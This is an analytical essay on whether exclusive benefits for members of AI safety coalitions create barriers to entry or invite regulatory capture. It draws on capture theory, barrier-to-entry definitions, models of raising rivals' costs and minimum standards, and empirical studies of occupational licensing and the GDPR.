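# Exclusive benefits for AI safety coalition members as barriers to entry and a route to regulatory capture

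## What developers are offered for cooperating on safety, and the objection to it

An AI safety coalition is any private or government-run arrangement in which companies that build AI models accept safety duties together. They may agree to test a model before release, report accidents, or hold a model back until its safeguards improve. One private example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and describes a voluntary agreement under which they share information.

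Members of a coalition sometimes receive exclusive benefits, which non-members do not get. Supporters see these benefits as payment for restraint that costs a company money. Critics see them as protection for established firms (incumbents) against firms trying to enter the market (entrants). Both sides are mainly thinking of frontier developers, the few companies whose models are at or near the highest capability available at a given time.

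### Why restraint may need a reward

A developer that spends two extra months testing a model bears the cost alone. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains that the model reaches the market later, customers go elsewhere, and the company risks losing the investors who would fund the computing for its next model. If the testing catches a dangerous flaw, the public avoids the harm, and rival developers avoid the anger and hurried legislation that an accident would bring on the whole industry. These rivals are free riders because they benefit without contributing to the testing. Felstead takes the general description from Amanda Askell and colleagues, who in 2019 called the race on safety a collective action problem, in which every developer would do better if all cooperated but each still believes it gains by defecting.

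Suppose, for illustration, that a delay costs a developer 10, brings that developer 4 in avoided accidents and better reputation, and brings everyone else 20. Society gains 24 at a cost of 10, but the developer loses 6. A reward worth more than 6 would make the delay worthwhile for the developer, but only if firms that skip the tests cannot get the same reward. The argument therefore justifies withholding the reward from firms that refuse the duties, but not from small or new firms that accept them.

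People inside the companies describe their position in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework able to slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", and that OpenAI cut its testing time before releases. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalls that the bar at Anthropic seemed high for any decision that risked the company falling behind. These accounts show that insiders believe a company that acts alone on safety puts itself at a disadvantage,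 but they don't measure that disadvantage, and companies that want relief from antitrust law have a reason to stress it.

A recent case points the other way. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, but a single price movement can't show how much was due to the delay and how much to other things investors learned that day. Few entrants could wait six weeks as comfortably as Anthropic, which had made its stock market debut eleven days earlier, after raising $81 billion.

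Developers can also be rewarded for restraint without joining a coalition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then became much more interested in the practice, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. Amodei is an executive with an interest in this account, but if it is even partly right, exclusive benefits need to add less incentive than the free-rider argument alone suggests. He does not think reputation provides all the incentive needed. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), presents coordinated slowing as a way to gain time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

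### What members can receive

The main exclusive benefits on offer or under discussion are these:

- Privileged testing access, which covers government testing, threat information and early use of restricted models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations a restricted model so that they could secure their software.
- Procurement preference, an advantage in winning government contracts. A ministry would grant one if it gave extra marks to bidders whose models had passed a government safety test.
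- Certification, a statement that a product or firm meets a standard. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an international forum that would certify companies and countries, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.
- Legal protection. SB 813, a California bill that Thomas describes, would license private verifiers, whose approval could bring AI companies benefits in liability cases.

Legal protection can also mean a safe harbour from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict competition among themselves. This is valuable to developers because, as Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, antitrust law might prevent them from agreeing to a pause at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

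Some of these benefits are much easier than others to extend to one more firm. A liability rule can cover a tenth developer as easily as a ninth. But government testers have limited hours, and a model that can find and exploit security flaws becomes riskier to share as more people have it. Limiting early access to such a model to a few firms is therefore easier to justify than limiting liability protection.

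### Two meanings of "barrier to entry"

Whether an exclusive benefit is a barrier to entry depends partly on how the term is defined. In *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, McAfee and Mialon (2004) trace decades of confusion to a disagreement between the economists Joe Bain and George Stigler. In 1956, Bain defined a barrier as an advantage of established sellers that lets them keep prices persistently above the competitive level without attracting new firms. Stigler defined it in 1968 as a cost of production that a firm seeking entry must bear and that firms already in the industry do not.

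A hypothetical $5 billion computing cluster is a barrier to entry under Bain's definition if its cost deters entrants while incumbents keep charging more than the competitive price. It may not be a barrier under Stigler's definition, because the incumbents had to buy clusters too. However, CentroCompetencia, a competition-policy publication, notes a debate over whether Stigler meant costs that incumbents do not bear now or costs that they have never borne. If the test is what incumbents pay today, the entrant's purchase is a barrier when incumbents have already paid off their clusters.

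Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, uses a small model to show the difference. Buyers demand Q = 1 − P units at price P, production costs nothing once a firm has set up, and each firm chooses its output given the others' output. The incumbent has already sunk a set-up cost Fi, which it cannot recover by leaving, and each entrant would have to sink Fe. With N entrants in the market, every firm earns 1/(N + 2)² before set-up costs, so N entrants can enter profitably only if Fe is below that figure, regardless of Fi.

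Stigler's and Bain's definitions can disagree, as a numerical example shows. If the incumbent and the entrant each face a cost of 0.12, a single entrant would earn 1/9, about 0.11, and lose money, so the incumbent keeps charging the monopoly price of 0.50. Under Stigler's definition, there is no barrier because the costs are equal. If the incumbent's cost is instead zero and the entrant's is 0.01, there is a barrier under Stigler's definition, yet seven entrants can enter profitably and the price falls to about 0.11. Schmalensee concludes that Bain's definition suits antitrust better, given that US antitrust policy aims to protect consumers.

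Courts have used different definitions of a barrier to entry. McAfee and Mialon cite a 1984 appeals ruling in a case against AT&T that treated the need for a large capital outlay as a barrier, and a 1986 ruling on hospital insurance that used Stigler's definition and found no barrier. Most competition agencies told the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that they don't need a fixed definition. Bain's definition also has a gap that matters for safety rules. It doesn't count an outright government ban on entry as a barrier if there are enough existing firms to keep prices competitive, as CentroCompetencia points out.

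Both definitions concern the long run, but delay can do harm sooner. McAfee and Mialon propose the term "antitrust barrier" for a cost that delays entry and so leaves society worse off than immediate entry at the same cost would. Stigler would probably not have objected. According to a US submission to the OECD (FTC, 2005), he argued that early twentieth-century mergers to monopoly had been profitable, even without a barrier in the strict sense, because new competitors took so long to arrive. Where developers replace their models within months, a certificate that takes a year to obtain may deter entrants more than its fee does.

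A coalition's entry conditions can be a barrier under one definition but not the other. If old members and new applicants all pay the same for a safety audit, the audit is not a barrier in Stigler's sense, though the charge may still keep firms out. If the founding members joined before the audit existed and never had to pay for it, it is a barrier in Stigler's sense too.

### Capture, lobbying and honest error

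A barrier to entry can arise without anyone intending it, but regulatory capture requires regulated firms to steer rules or regulators toward their own interests and away from the public's. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. Lobbying that leads to a good rule is therefore not capture, and Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable because companies hold technical knowledge that regulators lack. A needlessly expensive test is not capture either if it results from the regulator's own misjudgement rather than industry influence.

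The standard example comes from aviation. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, reports that the US Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk carriers, or major airlines, in 40 years. That record shows that entry was closed, but calling it capture also requires evidence that the airlines brought it about.

Capture can loosen rules as well as tighten them. The idea that incumbents seek strict rules to keep others out goes back to Stigler's 1971 theory of regulation, but when Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, most of the experts worried more about weak regulation or none. Most also did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI at that point. The interviews were few and predate the proposals of 2026, but they suggest that members could capture a coalition by making its safety test too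 easy, gaining a valuable badge for little restraint. Discussions of entry barriers tend to overlook this possibility.

### When a certificate becomes a licence

A licence is permission that a firm must have to operate or sell. A certificate states that a product or firm meets a standard, but firms without one may still sell. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recommends giving government the power to block a model's release, which would amount to licensing. SB 813 would create a form of certification, since participation is voluntary. Membership of FINRA, the industry body that regulates US stockbrokers, is in effect a licence, even though "membership" sounds voluntary. Thomas notes that every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities.

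Legislators can turn a certificate into a licence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed voluntary reviews that could later become conditions of market access. Buyers can have the same effect without a change in the law by refusing to deal with uncertified firms, and a minority of them may be enough. An extension of Schmalensee's model shows how. If the entrant's set-up cost is 0.08, one entrant can come in and earn 0.11. But if 30 per cent of buyers insist on a certificate the entrant cannot get, and the incumbent can charge those buyers a separate price, the entrant competes only for the other 70 per cent. It then earns 0.7/9, or about 0.078, which does not cover the set-up cost, so it stays out of the whole market even though most buyers do not care about the certificate. The figures are illustrative, but the mechanism operates wherever set-up costs are large relative to the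 sales an entrant can expect, and frontier AI is an obvious candidate.

### The objection in five premises

Those worried about entrenchment include investors in the incumbents. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, has warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could produce an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Such warnings usually make several claims without separating them. The full objection to exclusive benefits has five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

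1. The benefit is valuable in the market. A badge that no buyer notices excludes nobody. Procurement records bear on this, because they can show whether vendors with a particular approval win contracts that others cannot. So does the record in AI since 2023 of which companies received early access and what they gained from it.

2. Entrants find the benefit harder to get, for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer that fails because its model helps people build weapons is no evidence for the objection. One that fails for want of a compliance department is. Axios observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification, while startups and open-source developers would face a steeper climb. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so that compliance costs are no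 meaningful protection for incumbents. Cost comparisons can test that reply. Statistical studies of licensing and compliance rules can show whether similar requirements reduced entry in other industries, though few of those industries demanded so much capital at the start.

3. Incumbents influence the criteria. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei wants government to impose on every developer the testing and auditing that Anthropic has already adopted, which would give Anthropic a comparative advantage. The match is suggestive and no more, since a company that sincerely believed in a practice would also adopt it first and recommend it afterwards. Economic theory can say when an incumbent would profit from a stricter rule. To show actual influence takes a comparison of what companies asked for with what regulators or coalitions then adopted. Without this premise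 the objection is still a complaint about a barrier, but the charge of capture falls away.

4. The lost competition does real harm. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told US antitrust agencies in 2026 that the question about any collaboration is whether it hurts consumers, for instance by restricting output, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. Court rulings on closed memberships show how judges have weighed such harm, and statistical studies can measure prices and quality. AI adds a complication, because fewer frontier developers might also mean a slower and safer race. Formal models address that possibility, with answers that depend heavily on their assumptions.

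5. A less exclusive design would reward restraint as well. The free-rider argument requires a coalition to turn away developers that refuse its duties. It does not settle whether the coalition must also stay small, and a benefit may lose some of its pull once every competitor has it. Formal models can work out how large a reward has to be, and comparisons of admission systems, especially of closed ones that later opened, can show whether standards held up when more firms came in. If no open design pays developers enough to hold back, some exclusion may be the price of their restraint.

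## What economic theory predicts about safety rules and incumbents

An established firm can profit from a safety rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its competitors more. Economists have studied for more than fifty years when firms would seek such rules and when politicians would grant them. Other economists have shown that a minimum standard can leave buyers better off even though it shuts some sellers out.

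### Why an industry would want control over entry

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argues that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. He lists four favours an industry may want from government: money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that help or hinder related products, and price-fixing. US oil refiners, for example, obtained import quotas rather than money. The quotas cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices, while a cash payment of $2.5 billion would have suited the industry equally well. Stigler argues that refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. By the same logic, an AI developer thinking only of profit might prefer a certificate that newcomers cannot get to a testing grant open to everyone, even if the grant were worth more at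 first.

Such a rule can pass even though most people lose from it. Suppose it moves $600 million a year from 100 million customers to six companies. Each customer loses $6 a year, too little to justify an afternoon studying the rule, while each company gains $100 million and can afford lobbyists. Stigler adds that people vote on bundles of policies, so a politician cannot win office by uniting everyone who dislikes one subsidy or another. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

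But Stigler's logic can also lead to safety rules that are too weak. Suppose a rule costs six companies $100 million each and spares 100 million people an expected harm worth $10 each. Society gains $400 million on net, but each company has a strong reason to fight the rule and no individual has much reason to defend it. Whether incumbents support or fight a rule depends on whether it brings them more in higher prices than it costs them in compliance.

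Some of Stigler's evidence comes from trucking. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. Across 48 states, weight limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways ran longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. Together, these factors explained about half the variation between states. The link with road quality suggests that legislators also had a public-interest reason for the limits, which was to prevent damage to the roads. Stigler's tests on occupational licensing were weaker, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant.

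The oil quotas also show that small firms can do well in politics. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use, and the largest 3.8 per cent. Stigler thought this was typical of industries with many firms, because political strength does not follow market share. A small AI developer already in business might win an exemption in the same way, but a company not yet founded cannot lobby for one.

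### Why politicians give incumbents only part of what they want

In Stigler's account, one group gains at everyone else's expense. *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) shows why a regulator would rather divide the gains. The regulator wants the largest possible majority, M(p, π), which shrinks as the price p rises and grows as the industry's profit π rises. Starting from the monopoly price, a small price cut costs the industry almost no profit but pleases every buyer. A regulator who cares at all about buyers' votes therefore keeps cutting the price until the votes gained from a further cut equal the votes lost through lower profits.

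In Schmalensee's example, buyers demand 1 − P units at price P and production costs nothing, so the monopoly price is 0.50. If a regulator values a dollar of profit twice as highly as a dollar of benefit to buyers, its best price is 0.33. (This calculation uses fixed weights for simplicity, while Peltzman lets them change as either side gains more.) The industry's profit falls only from 0.25 to 0.22, so partial capture can leave firms with almost nine-tenths of monopoly profit.

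Peltzman also finds that regulators gain least from regulating an oligopoly, a market with a few competing sellers, because its price already lies between the competitive and monopoly levels. Frontier AI looks like such a market, but it also has growing demand and falling costs, which enlarge the gains a regulator can distribute and shift their division toward consumers. The model therefore gives no clear forecast of how much regulation the industry will get or whom it will favour.

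### What a regulator can hide

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal version 1991) models capture as a regulated firm rewarding an agency for withholding information. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low. Congress does not, and relies on the agency, which sometimes finds out. The agency can prove what it found or pretend that it found nothing. If Congress doesn't learn the firm's costs, it has to leave a low-cost firm some extra profit to keep it from posing as a high-cost one. The firm will share that profit with an agency that keeps quiet, perhaps by offering its officials jobs later.

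Suppose the agency's silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and each dollar's worth of favours costs the firm $2 because of legal risk and waste. The firm can then offer favours worth at most $5 million, so Congress must pay the agency at least that much extra for reporting the truth. To save money, Congress also reduces what the firm stands to gain. It does this by covering more of a high-cost firm's expenses, which weakens that firm's incentive to cut them. The threat of capture therefore raises costs even when the agency never accepts a favour.

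This model has a single regulated monopoly and no entrants, so it applies to AI only by analogy. An agency might discover that a cheap test catches as many dangerous AI models as an expensive one. Incumbents that can easily afford the expensive test would benefit if the legislature never learned of this discovery.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare two ways of harming a competitor. A firm that sells below cost to ruin its rivals loses money now in the hope of higher prices later, and the largest firm loses the most because it sells the most. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if the rivals stay in business, because they sell less and the price rises. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards as a way to raise rivals' costs that may cost a dominant firm almost nothing.

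Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small rivals that take the market price as given. The dominant firm gains if, at its existing output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Let ΔMC be the increase in what it costs a small rival to make one more unit. The price then rises by

ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εs)],

where σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price and εs how strongly the small rivals' supply does. If the two responses are equal and the dominant firm has half the market, a $3 increase in rivals' costs raises the price by $1. If it has 90 per cent of the market, the same increase raises the price by only 27 cents. A firm that has almost no rivals left gains little by burdening them.

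A certificate with a flat annual fee of $5 million would cost an incumbent selling 100 million units 5 cents a unit, and a rival selling 1 million units $5 a unit. The fee does not change the cost of making one more unit, so it raises the product's price only if it drives rivals out or stops others from entering.

Suppose the product sells for $10, each small rival earns $3 a unit before paying the fee, and a 1 per cent price rise cuts purchases by about 2 per cent. The $5 million annual fee turns a small rival's yearly profit of $3 million into a loss of $2 million, so the rival leaves. If ten such rivals leave and the incumbent keeps its output unchanged, the price rises by about 49 cents and the incumbent gains about $44 million a year after paying for its own certificate. If there was only one rival, its exit raises the price by about 5 cents, which is just enough to cover the incumbent's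 fee. If buyers can switch to an uncertified product at $10, the price does not rise and the incumbent is $5 million a year worse off.

The incumbent's advantage in this example comes from the flat fee, not from the strictness of the test. If every firm instead paid 5 cents per unit sold, the price would rise by less than 5 cents and the incumbent would lose. The uncertified product also matters because it separates harm to a competitor from harm to buyers. A test published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the same distinction. Under that test, exclusion creates market power only if it both raises rivals' costs and gives the excluding firm power over price. Even then, the test allows the conduct if it is the only way to achieve an overriding gain in efficiency.

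The burden of a rule can also shift to smaller firms without any lobbying. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI capabilities advance quickly, so a fixed threshold written for today's frontier models will later cover models from smaller firms that may be unable to comply. An incumbent that supports such a threshold may look public-spirited at first, because it is one of the few companies bearing the compliance costs, and still benefit a few years later when the rule burdens its smaller competitors.

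### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe alliances between sincere and self-interested supporters of the same rule. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups did not have to meet or like each other. The Baptists supplied a respectable public argument that the bootleggers could not have made themselves.

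The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance to state regulation, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, but argues that their warnings make it easier for incumbents to support burdensome rules without appearing self-serving. It also argues that incumbents have a strong motive, since quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023 and new entrants have matched or overtaken established firms. These trends explain why incumbents might want protection, but also suggest that incumbents have not obtained much so far.

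Laffont and Tirole describe a case in which a campaign helps the firm it targets. A factory pollutes, and local residents want it to produce less. If the regulatory agency doesn't tell Congress what the factory's costs are, Congress settles for lower output, so the agency's silence benefits both the residents and the firm. The better the residents organise, the more profit the firm keeps. This can reverse if Congress can close the factory, because it may prefer closure to paying the firm without knowing its costs. By analogy, safety advocates would be much less useful allies to a developer if the government could block its model altogether.

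A supporter's motive does not settle whether a rule is good. Sunday closing laws prevented the same number of drunken accidents whether or not bootleggers liked them. But motive can be weak evidence. Suppose half of all proposed rules are good, and incumbents support 40 per cent of the good ones and 80 per cent of the bad ones. An incumbent's support then lowers the chance that a rule is good from one half to one third. If incumbents support good and bad rules equally often, their support is no evidence at all. Nobody has measured these percentages for AI, so people who treat a company's endorsement as proof of capture are assuming what they need to show. Support for a rule that would cost the supporter more than it would cost its rivals is better evidence of sincerity, although sincere people support bad rules too.

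Companies also have reasons to seek regulation other than excluding competitors. An American Enterprise Institute commentary argues that technology companies often want rules that reduce their legal risk and uncertainty, and cites the patchwork of state privacy bills. A single clear rule could be just as useful to entrants, since entrants have fewer lawyers to track fifty states' laws.

### When minimum standards help buyers

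*Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) makes the strongest economic case for a standard that keeps some sellers out. When only sellers know the quality of what they offer, buyers will pay only for average quality. The best sellers cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more good sellers leave. A minimum standard can stop this decline by removing the worst sellers.

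In an invented example of the model, sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each seller's cost equals its quality. Buyers will pay three times the average quality, minus the share of all sellers who are in the market. If everyone sells, the average quality is 0.5 and the price is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The better half of the sellers then leave because their costs exceed the price, and the price falls to 0.25. Sellers keep leaving and the price keeps halving until no market remains.

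Now suppose a regulator bars every seller with quality below one third. The remaining sellers have an average quality of 0.67 and can charge 1.33, which covers even the best seller's costs. Buyers and sellers together gain 0.67, the most any standard can achieve here. Sellers who set the standard to maximise their joint profit would instead bar everyone below one half. The price would rise to 1.75 and profits from 0.44 to 0.50, while buyers' gain would fall from 0.22 to 0.13. Leland concludes more generally that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. But in this example the sellers' standard still produces a total gain of 0.63, compared with nothing if there is no standard. Evidence of capture can therefore be a reason to change who sets a standard without being a reason to abolish it.

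In Leland's model, professionals benefit from a strict test because people who fail it are barred from practising. A coalition that only issues certificates cannot stop uncertified rivals from selling, so its members may prefer an easy test that costs them less to pass. A standard is therefore more likely to be too strict under a licence, and too lax under a certificate that buyers treat as optional.

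Two later papers narrow Leland's result. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirms that quality can decline in this way, but shows that licensing is not always desirable if better suppliers have lower opportunity costs, meaning they give up less by serving the market. Berk and van Binsbergen (2019), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, find that driving out sellers who cannot do the job may hurt buyers when skill is scarce. Prices are already lower because buyers risk hiring a charlatan, and removing charlatans reduces competition and raises prices. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), they also found that merely informing buyers about quality can hurt them, so certification does not avoid the problem.

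Their argument works only if buyers bear the risk. If a criminal uses a cheap, poorly tested model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers even if it never bought anything from the developer, and the model's price does not fall to reflect the harm. Voluntary certification has the same weakness. The blog Healthcare Economist, in its summary of Leland's model, suggests that certification would often be better than licensing, but customers have little reason to pay extra for safety that mostly protects other people. For the most serious AI risks, the case for a compulsory standard therefore depends more on harm to outsiders than on buyers' ignorance. Standard economic models also treat lower output as a loss, which may be wrong if some of the output is dangerous.

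In theory, a coalition can also have a reason to stay small even if its members do not want higher prices. *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995) shows that sellers may benefit from setting and enforcing their own quality standards when buyers can judge a product only after using it. Their incentive weakens as monitoring becomes more expensive and as the number of members grows. An open coalition may therefore need outside enforcement where a small one would not.

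### What the models leave open

None of these models gives the size of the effect. Peltzman acknowledges that his analysis does not show whether the regulated price would differ more than trivially from the monopoly price or the competitive one. In the certification example, the incumbent's result ranges from a gain of $44 million to a loss of $5 million, depending only on the number of small rivals and whether buyers have an alternative. Nobody has published reliable figures for these conditions in frontier AI.

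History also counts against the broadest version of the theory. An essay in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, notes that the United States dismantled much of its control over entry and prices in trucking, airlines and natural gas in the 1970s and early 1980s, soon after Stigler argued that industries obtain such control. Another ProMarket essay rejects his claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", but accepts that they have done so in some important cases.

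A model also cannot show which cases those are, but the details of a rule sometimes can. The Texas truck limits are persuasive evidence of railway influence because the number of stations on a truck's route has nothing to do with how much the truck damages the road. Comparable evidence in AI would be a requirement that burdens newcomers without adding safety.

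## Statistical studies of licensing and compliance rules

Economists test theories of entry barriers by comparing places, occupations or products that face different rules. These comparisons are difficult mainly because governments do not choose rules at random. A state may license an occupation because the work is dangerous or because its members lobby well, and the danger or the lobbying could affect prices and employment even without the licence. The reliability of a study therefore depends on its comparison group.

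### Starting a firm or entering an occupation

*The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) counted the official steps needed to open an ordinary company in 85 countries in 1999. Opening one required two procedures over two business days in Canada, 16 procedures over 62 days in Italy, and 19 procedures over 149 days in Mozambique. The average was about ten procedures, 47 days, and fees equal to 47 per cent of a year's income per person.

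Djankov and colleagues found no sign that countries with more of these procedures had better products, cleaner water or fewer accidental poisonings, which would be expected if the procedures screened out bad firms. They did find more corruption in those countries. Among countries with similar incomes, a difference of ten procedures was associated with a difference in corruption scores about as large as the gap between France and Italy.

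These results support Stigler's theory of capture less than they seem to. If entry rules mainly protected incumbents, firms in heavily regulated countries should earn more, but a rough check of listed companies' returns showed no sign of this. Surveys reported weaker competition in those countries, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for countries' income. They concluded that the main winners were politicians and officials, who could collect bribes for waiving the rules.

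The study's chief weakness is that the researchers could not measure all the relevant differences between countries. A country with poor courts, for example, might need more paperwork and also suffer more corruption. The researchers also based their count on a hypothetical company exempt from industry-specific rules, and less than 5 per cent of the procedures concerned safety, health or the environment. The findings are therefore a better guide to the effects of general paperwork than to those of a test for dangerous products.

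Comparing US states avoids many of these national differences. States differ in which occupations they license. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, but Wisconsin does not. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses this variation to compare each occupation in each state with the same occupation elsewhere and with other occupations in the same state. Going from no licensing to full licensing raised wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but cut employment by 29 per cent.

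Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing reduced the value that workers and customers obtained from an occupation by about 12 per cent, and that workers bore 70 per cent of the loss. They also estimate that customers valued licensed work more, which made up for 80 per cent of the price increase, while higher wages made up for only 60 per cent of what workers gave up to qualify.

People in an occupation often support licensing it, even though workers lose most. Kleiner and Soltas point out that if a law exempts those already working, the burden falls on those who enter later. The same would happen if a coalition's founders never had to pay for its safety audit.

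The 29 per cent estimate depends on these states differing more or less arbitrarily in which occupations they license. If states tend to license occupations that are already small, for instance, the true effect is smaller. The study also covers only occupations that some states license and others don't. Its results suggest that licensing does more good than harm in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, where licensing would raise what customers are willing to pay by about 50 per cent.

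The estimated 12 per cent loss also excludes harm to third parties, such as a passer-by injured at a building site. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that such harm could justify some licences. This omission matters for AI because harm to third parties is the main argument for a compulsory standard.

### Technology markets after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on May 25, 2018. It imposed duties on firms of all sizes, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, but did not require them to obtain a licence.

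Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, appearing as a user in France. They recorded which outside vendors each site used for advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and other services. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, sites used 15 per cent fewer vendors, mostly dropping smaller ones. A standard index of concentration, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, rose by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171.

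Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 99 per cent of the time. Among the other vendors, concentration fell by 6 per cent.

The law allowed websites to use small vendors, but Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites preferred large ones because they offered better products or seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. Concentration rose by 17 per cent even on sites without a tool for requesting consent, compared with 20 per cent on sites that had one. This counts against the rival explanation that well-known companies find it easier to get users' consent.

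By the end of 2018, the overall number of vendors per site and their concentration had returned to their old levels. Only advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, was still clearly affected, with concentration 6 per cent higher. Weak enforcement may explain the recovery, since regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020. Another possible reason is that websites had been adding vendors for years and kept doing so.

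Johnson and colleagues could not separate these explanations because the law affected websites around the world, leaving no clean control group. The sudden drop in the first week is therefore much better evidence than the figures for later months. They also counted links between websites and vendors, so their data cannot show whether prices rose.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger effects, but its evidence is weaker. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019, and reports that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and cut the entry of new ones by 47 per cent.

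The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers could not predict which apps would succeed, so the higher costs under the law seem to have prevented successes as well as failures. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that users will eventually lose 32 per cent of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

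Two researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was removing outdated apps from its store around the time of the GDPR. It had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it removed many that did not. More than a month before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number in its store fell only from 2.03 million to 1.96 million between the second and third quarters of 2018.

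This objection seriously undermines the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of apps. It weakens the finding on new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues show that entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. However, entry began to fall in both stores before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues believe, but a maturing market could have produced the same decline. The study also lacked a good control group, because the law applied to nearly all apps.

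In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey left out developers who had quit altogether, so these figures probably understate the effect. They suggest that the GDPR discouraged some entry, but they do not show that it caused the whole 47 per cent fall.

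### Who waits longest for approval

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that pioneers were at a disadvantage in the approval process for medical devices, although earlier research had found that they had an advantage in the process for new drugs. A pioneer that is approved first can sell while its competitors are still waiting, which might give it a separate advantage.

Stern used approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first firm in each new category of device with the next firm to enter it. Approval took 34 per cent longer for the pioneers, or 7.2 months, which implies a wait of about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 months for its first follower. By a rough estimate, the delay costs at least 7 per cent of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

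Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* attributes the delay to uncertainty about the regulatory process. The technical novelty of a device explained little of it. A pioneer may have to work out with the regulator what evidence a new type of device needs, and followers can then provide the same kind of evidence.

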